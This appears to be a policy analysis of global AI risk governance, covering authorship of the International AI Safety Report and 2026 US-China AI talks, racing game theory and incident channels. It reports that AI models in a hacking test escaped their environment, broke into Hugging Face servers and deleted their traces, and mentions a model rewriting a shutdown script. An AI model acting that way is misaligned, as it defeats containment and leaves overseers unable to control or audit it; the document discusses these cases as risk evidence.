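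By this measure, the United States had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbors and old allies such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had no significant link with each other. American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but the number grew more slowly than expected from the two countries' total output.

The team also tracked how *z* changed between 2000 and 2021 for the 30 countries that publish the most AI research. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A large group, including Brazil and Russia, moved closer only to China. India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States.

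Gallo and colleagues conclude that developing countries integrate only with China. That conclusion is too broad, because the 30 countries that publish the most don't include most developing countries, and the group that moved toward China includes rich countries such as Spain. The result also describes how links are changing, not how strong they are now. India moved away from the United States but still has a significant link with it. Some of the groupings also depend on the method. When the team used a modified random model, Australia moved closer to both the United States and China instead of only to China.

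The study can't show how countries cooperate on safety. It covers every kind of AI paper, and safety made up about 2 percent of AI articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count. A Brazilian and a Chinese researcher who write a paper together on detecting crop disease may never have discussed loss of control. The papers also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before Concordia began to count Chinese safety research. Repeating the analysis for safety alone would be difficult, since most pairs of countries would have too few joint papers to compare reliably with the number expected by chance.

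Researchers in France, Japan or Canada are more likely than those in Britain to have growing ties with both American and Chinese colleagues, so they may be well placed to connect the two sides. Bengio's base in Montreal may therefore be an advantage for both of the assessments he leads.

### Should countries accept assessments they didn't write?

Critics argue that most countries are expected to accept risk assessments they did little to write. Governments use these assessments to decide which dangers deserve laws and money, and a country that only comments on a draft has little say in which dangers the assessment covers. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) object to inviting poorer countries to the sidelines of meetings or asking them to sign agreements others have drafted, and want these countries to help start such efforts. Danish (2026) adds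 in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that so many organizations now discuss AI rules that developing countries' priorities often get lost. By a UN estimate, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions.

The choice of subjects supports this argument. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them to focus on new risks from the most capable systems. Bengio's team had a good reason, since the UN panel was going to cover the broader subjects. But the African Union's AI strategy lists environmental harm and threats to African values and knowledge as separate categories of risk. A team with several African writers might have made a different choice.

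Local knowledge also matters for the risks that remained. The UN panel points out that safeguards designed elsewhere may not recognize an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. It also cites an error few people in London or San Francisco would have noticed, in which a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

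The usual argument against choosing writers by nationality is that expertise is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. Someone who has never had access to a frontier model's test results can't say much about whether the tests are sound. Choosing writers by nationality could therefore make the report more representative but wrong about the hardest technical questions.

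This reply explains why Rwanda has no writer, but not why Britain has 11 and China only one. China produced 35 of the 107 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count. If writers were distributed like notable models, about ten of the 30 whose country is clear would work in China. Safety research is a fairer standard than model building. Chinese authors contributed to about 12 percent of safety articles between 2017 and 2022, which would still suggest three or four writers. Britain's large share probably owes more to the English language, its many safety organizations and its AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat.

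A country that helps write a document won't necessarily accept it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, but Okolo and Raji note that none of them had signed it by July 2025. Governments have less reason to withhold support from a scientific report, though, because unlike a treaty it creates no legal duties.

Bengio's team could widen participation without lowering its standards by recruiting writers for the subjects they know best. A fraud researcher in Nairobi could help write the section on AI-assisted crime, and someone at Shanghai AI Laboratory could help write the section on testing for dangerous capabilities. The secretariat could also publish the advisory panel's comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments. Readers could then see whether a comment from Rwanda or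 Indonesia had changed the text.

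## The 2026 talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI risk and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Their officials discussed AI at least once, in September, during trade negotiations. Another round was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Neither has promised to slow AI development, and there is no public sign that either has asked the other to.

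### The argument that restraint is futile

Many people in the American AI industry think a joint slowdown is out of reach. Thompson sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. The United States must slow AI development before anyone builds a system that people can't control.
2. It can't do so unless China does the same.
3. China won't.
4. So the United States can't slow down.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But anyone who accepts the first premise thinks that continuing AI development at full speed could end in catastrophe, and should therefore be looking hard for a way to change China's position rather than defending current American strategy.

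The second step treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table gives invented values for how well the United States would do.

| American choice | If China slows down | If China races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is the best result | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the winner may lose control of its AI | 2 | 1 |

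If winning alone is the best result, the United States and China each get 4 by racing while the other slows down, 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 by slowing down while the other races. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. Talks then won't help unless the two countries can enforce a deal.

The bottom row describes a winner whose AI may escape its control. Here the United States does better by slowing down if China does too. Let *p* be the probability that China slows down. Slowing is then worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when

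3*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/2

The United States would need only enough evidence to think that China was more likely than not to slow down. Inspections and shared test results could provide some of that evidence. People who accept the first step of the argument should prefer this version, since they already believe that uncontrolled AI endangers whoever builds it.

The answer also depends on how bad falling behind would be. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that losing to China would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that nuclear security specialists find this scenario very hard to believe. If China gained a smaller advantage from racing alone, so that the 0 in the table became 0.5, the United States should slow down whenever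 *p* was above one-third.

### The July escape and Amodei's proposal

Some of the best evidence for the first step came in July. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) described the case for readers of the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could hack, and had relaxed their safety restrictions but blocked direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

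People regained control, so the episode falls well short of the strictest definition of loss of control. It is still a bad sign that a leading company failed to contain models during a test of their hacking skills. A slowdown would help if companies used the time to build better containment, but not if they just ran the same tests later.

In September, after several Anthropic researchers had warned of extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development. Fang Shimin (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger from AI?"), reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said people were exaggerating the danger. So did the head of Hugging Face, although his company had been the victim in July, and he compared AI developers who warn about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking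 about global warming. Fang, a well-known Chinese science writer, dismisses extinction as science fiction but thinks AI systems able to improve themselves could get out of control and cause a disaster.

Beijing accused Amodei's side of "fearmongering." That charge is hard to reconcile with what the Party's own outlets had been publishing. Zhong had written in July that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the escape partly on America's market-led approach, which Zhong said pays too little attention to safety.

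### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

President Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, and the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Their last formal discussion of AI risks was in May 2024, according to the Concordia AI newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That discussion led to an agreement later that year that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and could begin within four to eight weeks.

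The talks took about four months. On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly about trade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides would keep discussing AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. President Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 25 the White House announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, and China confirmed both the next day.

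Each government published its own text, and the two differ slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November." In the Chinese version, the countries agreed to establish a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "in November."

The two governments also gave the dialogue different names. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while China's English text calls it an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence," but nothing in the Chinese text indicates this. An American reader could easily think the dialogue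 is only about machines far smarter than people, but it also covers ordinary chatbots.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC). Afterward, Bessent called an agreement on military AI one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but at others he spoke only of "major" actions. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might break the agreement under the first description but not the second.

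BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than Bessent's interview. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety. These positions are compatible only if the guardrails are few, bilateral and probably voluntary.

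### Has the dialogue met?

The United States and China have held one AI dialogue, according to China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying on September 24 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks. In later announcements, both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which supports China's account.

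There is no comparable statement about November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the summit, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said the next session was scheduled for November, in a caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?").

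Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. The conversation would be a poor substitute, because two presidents who also have to discuss tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments can't settle how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. If an AI agent run by a company in Hangzhou broke into an Ohio hospital's network while looking for data, American officials might think that China had ordered an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could misread a malfunction in this way, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. A quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation if Washington believed it.

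EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke with people involved in the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") gives the fullest list of what the governments need to settle. They would first need a common definition of a major risk. They would then have to agree on which events to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report one.

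An incident is hard to define. Officials would soon stop reading the alerts if every test in which a DeepSeek model rewrote a shutdown script counted, but they would often learn of a dangerous model too late if the definition covered only real-world damage.

By Fang's account, OpenAI didn't know what its models had done in the July escape, because they had deleted the traces of their activity. Hugging Face found the intrusion and told OpenAI. A government can't warn of an incident that its own companies haven't noticed, so the channel would also have to let the victim's government ask whether the other side recognizes an intruder.

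Both governments would have reasons to withhold information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who think the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read those comments too. If either government honestly reported that a model had escaped its test environment, it would reveal roughly how capable the model was.

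*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. Meetings on definitions are therefore worth holding even if they produce no agreement, since an official is more likely to trust an alert from someone they have already met.

### How long the American lead would last

The second step of the futility argument, that the United States can't slow down alone, depends on the size of its lead. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use energy less efficiently.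 Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap, which is about five to one in the largest known clusters.

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. China catches up after

*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*) months

If the United States had an eight-month lead, it could work at half speed for 16 months, or at three-quarters speed for 32, before losing that lead. The eight-month figure is only an illustration, but any real lead allows some slowing. The second step is therefore true only of a long or drastic slowdown.

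The American lead might last longer than the formula predicts. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. If they learn much of what they know from American models, they will slow down when the Americans do. But if the Americans stopped publishing and releasing models and did not slow their research, Chinese companies would fall further behind and have more reason to distrust talk of a joint slowdown.

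Bessent, by contrast, argues that keeping the lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals or spies might use in cyberattacks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left the chip dispute unresolved.

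The gap also affects what each side wants from the talks. The United States, which is ahead, would like to keep its lead and stop dangerous abilities from spreading. China would like chips, and will suspect any rule that keeps it behind. It may also regard the worst dangers as a problem for others to solve. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has doubted that Chinese models are capable enough to pose these risks yet. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories expect American ones to do the hard work on alignment and expect to be able to use the results.

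Xu's doubt is reasonable for the most extreme risks but not for hacking, as Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 showed.

### Has China refused to slow down?

The third step, that China won't slow down, is mostly a prediction, because nobody seems to have made Beijing an offer. Chinese officials often speak as though they would consider limits. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off." In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control and that the faster it advances, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against losing control, according to China News Service's *人工智能向何处去？习近平强调八个字* (2026) ("Where is AI heading?").

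The strongest statement appeared in *Qiushi* itself on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* is the Party's most authoritative journal, so its editors must consider this an acceptable view for officials to hold. TC260's framework had already covered loss of control.

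None of this shows a willingness to slow AI development. One of Qing Yuan's remedies is to use AI to help regulators keep up. Sheehan says China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, and their main policy for it, "AI+," is to put it into every industry. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company was committed to building artificial general intelligence. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could manage its own improvement.

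The United States hasn't offered to slow down either. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow AI development. A Chinese official could make the same futility argument about the United States and cite Trump's own words as evidence.

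China would probably reject a proposal for a general slowdown today. Narrower limits are more promising, because the two countries have already agreed to some, covering nuclear weapons in 2024 and, by Bessent's account, other military decisions in 2026. Companies in both countries have also delayed releases without waiting for the other country to go first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, though delaying a release doesn't slow research.

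### Open-weight models

Neither the US nor the Chinese government controls a model once its trained parameters are public, so any agreement between them would have a gap. For example, a rule that companies must screen every request to a model with advanced hacking skills wouldn't cover the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

Such a rule would therefore have to apply before release. Abiri's article calls for the dialogue to address what developers must do before they release a system. American and Chinese officials have also discussed sharing methods for testing models before release, which would be a first step.

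The two sides start far apart on open-source models. In May, Bessent described the main purpose of the talks as keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and publishing a model's parameters gives it to everyone. Xi encouraged open source in his July speech. Open release is also a cheap way for Chinese companies to win users abroad when they can't match American data centers, so a ban on it would hurt China much more than the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that AI security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models.

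Chinese writers do acknowledge the danger. Qing Yuan complains that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce fake recordings of politicians, and that a single flaw in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Governments' differing rules for reporting such flaws delayed the response.

The United States and China might find it easier to agree to delay the release of open-weight models than to ban them. If a closed American model gains a new hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, software companies have eight months to find and fix the security holes. Both countries have hospitals and power grids to protect, so both would benefit from a longer interval. They could agree to test open-weight models for a few named abilities and to withhold the parameters until defenders had caught up.

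### Three explanations of Beijing's position

Analysts disagree about why China talks about AI risk the way it does. Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, attributes this to officials' wish for both control and speed. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) similarly describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. If this is right, Beijing will accept safety rules that give it more power over its own companies, such as tests before release, and resist rules that delay useful products or let foreigners inspect its laboratories. Xi may mean control by the Party as much as control by humanity when he calls for "human control."

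Chan compares AI with climate change, which China's leaders once treated mainly as a foreign concern. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. Officials wanted more power stations because peak demand for electricity in parts of the country often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. They argued that rich countries should cut emissions first. Some commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy," a Western plot to hold back China's development.

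In Chan's account, the turning point came when the government studied the effects on China itself. Twelve agencies worked for four years on a national assessment, published in 2006, which found that worsening droughts and other changes already threatened the country's food supply. In 2011 China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and the talk of conspiracy stopped, perhaps partly because of censorship. Chan thinks the same could happen with large-scale AI risks even if policymakers don't believe superintelligence is near.

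The comparison is useful but optimistic. Twenty-three years passed between the founding of the panel and the five-year plan, and AI is changing much faster than the climate. Cutting emissions also gave China new industries and made it less dependent on imported oil and gas. Slowing AI down would bring no similar benefits, although better safeguards might help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A Chinese assessment of how AI agents could damage the country's own power grid would suggest that officials were following the path Chan describes.

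Other analysts emphasize the suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment, much like the supposed low-carbon conspiracy. There is plenty of evidence of this suspicion. On November 16, the day the *Qiushi* article came out, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry's spokesperson objected to "small circles" that shut others out (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Qing Yuan blames export controls for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment would require. Xi has likewise called on countries to oppose stretching "national security" to cover AI and putting one's own security above that of others.

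Suspicion alone can't explain why China joined the talks, or why the *Qiushi* article both complains about export controls and warns about human survival. Someone can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Americans exploit the danger, and Cai's conditions reflect both views. She wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into a framework the United States defined alone.

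Lee's account fits the events of 2026 best, because it explains why Beijing supports human control so readily in speeches while pushing AI into every industry. But China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain it probably explains more about the terms it will accept from Washington. If that suspicion is the main obstacle, China should become more willing to share test results when the United States relaxes its export controls on chips, whereas relaxing them would make little difference if the Party mainly wants control at home.

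### What researchers can and can't do

Chinese researchers did much of the preparatory work for the talks. In the days around the May summit, Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrow steps, including exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, work on common terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so Sun proposed extending the agreement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules.

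Four months later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Xiao's proposal may have helped, but both countries already have hotlines for other kinds of crisis, so officials could easily have thought of the channel themselves.

International research has also reached people who advise the Chinese government. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global task. The think tank warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and said only China and the United States had the power to lead an effective response. This citation is better evidence of the report's influence than the article by two research assistants at Fudan, though it reflects the opinion of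 a think tank, not the government.

The talks would next benefit from technical experts, because officials can't decide which model failures deserve an alert without people who know how often those failures occur and how to measure them. Researchers at Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and their counterparts in the United States and Britain, already test for such failures. In October, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Local governments might help too. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could try it first.

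Researchers have much less influence over the decisions that matter most for trust. The trade officials who hold the talks also negotiate tariffs. Safety researchers don't decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China or whether Z.ai may publish its next model. Most of the Beijing students in Corvino and Li's survey doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between the two countries, but they have no say in whether the countries cooperate either. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and the future of their tariff truce.
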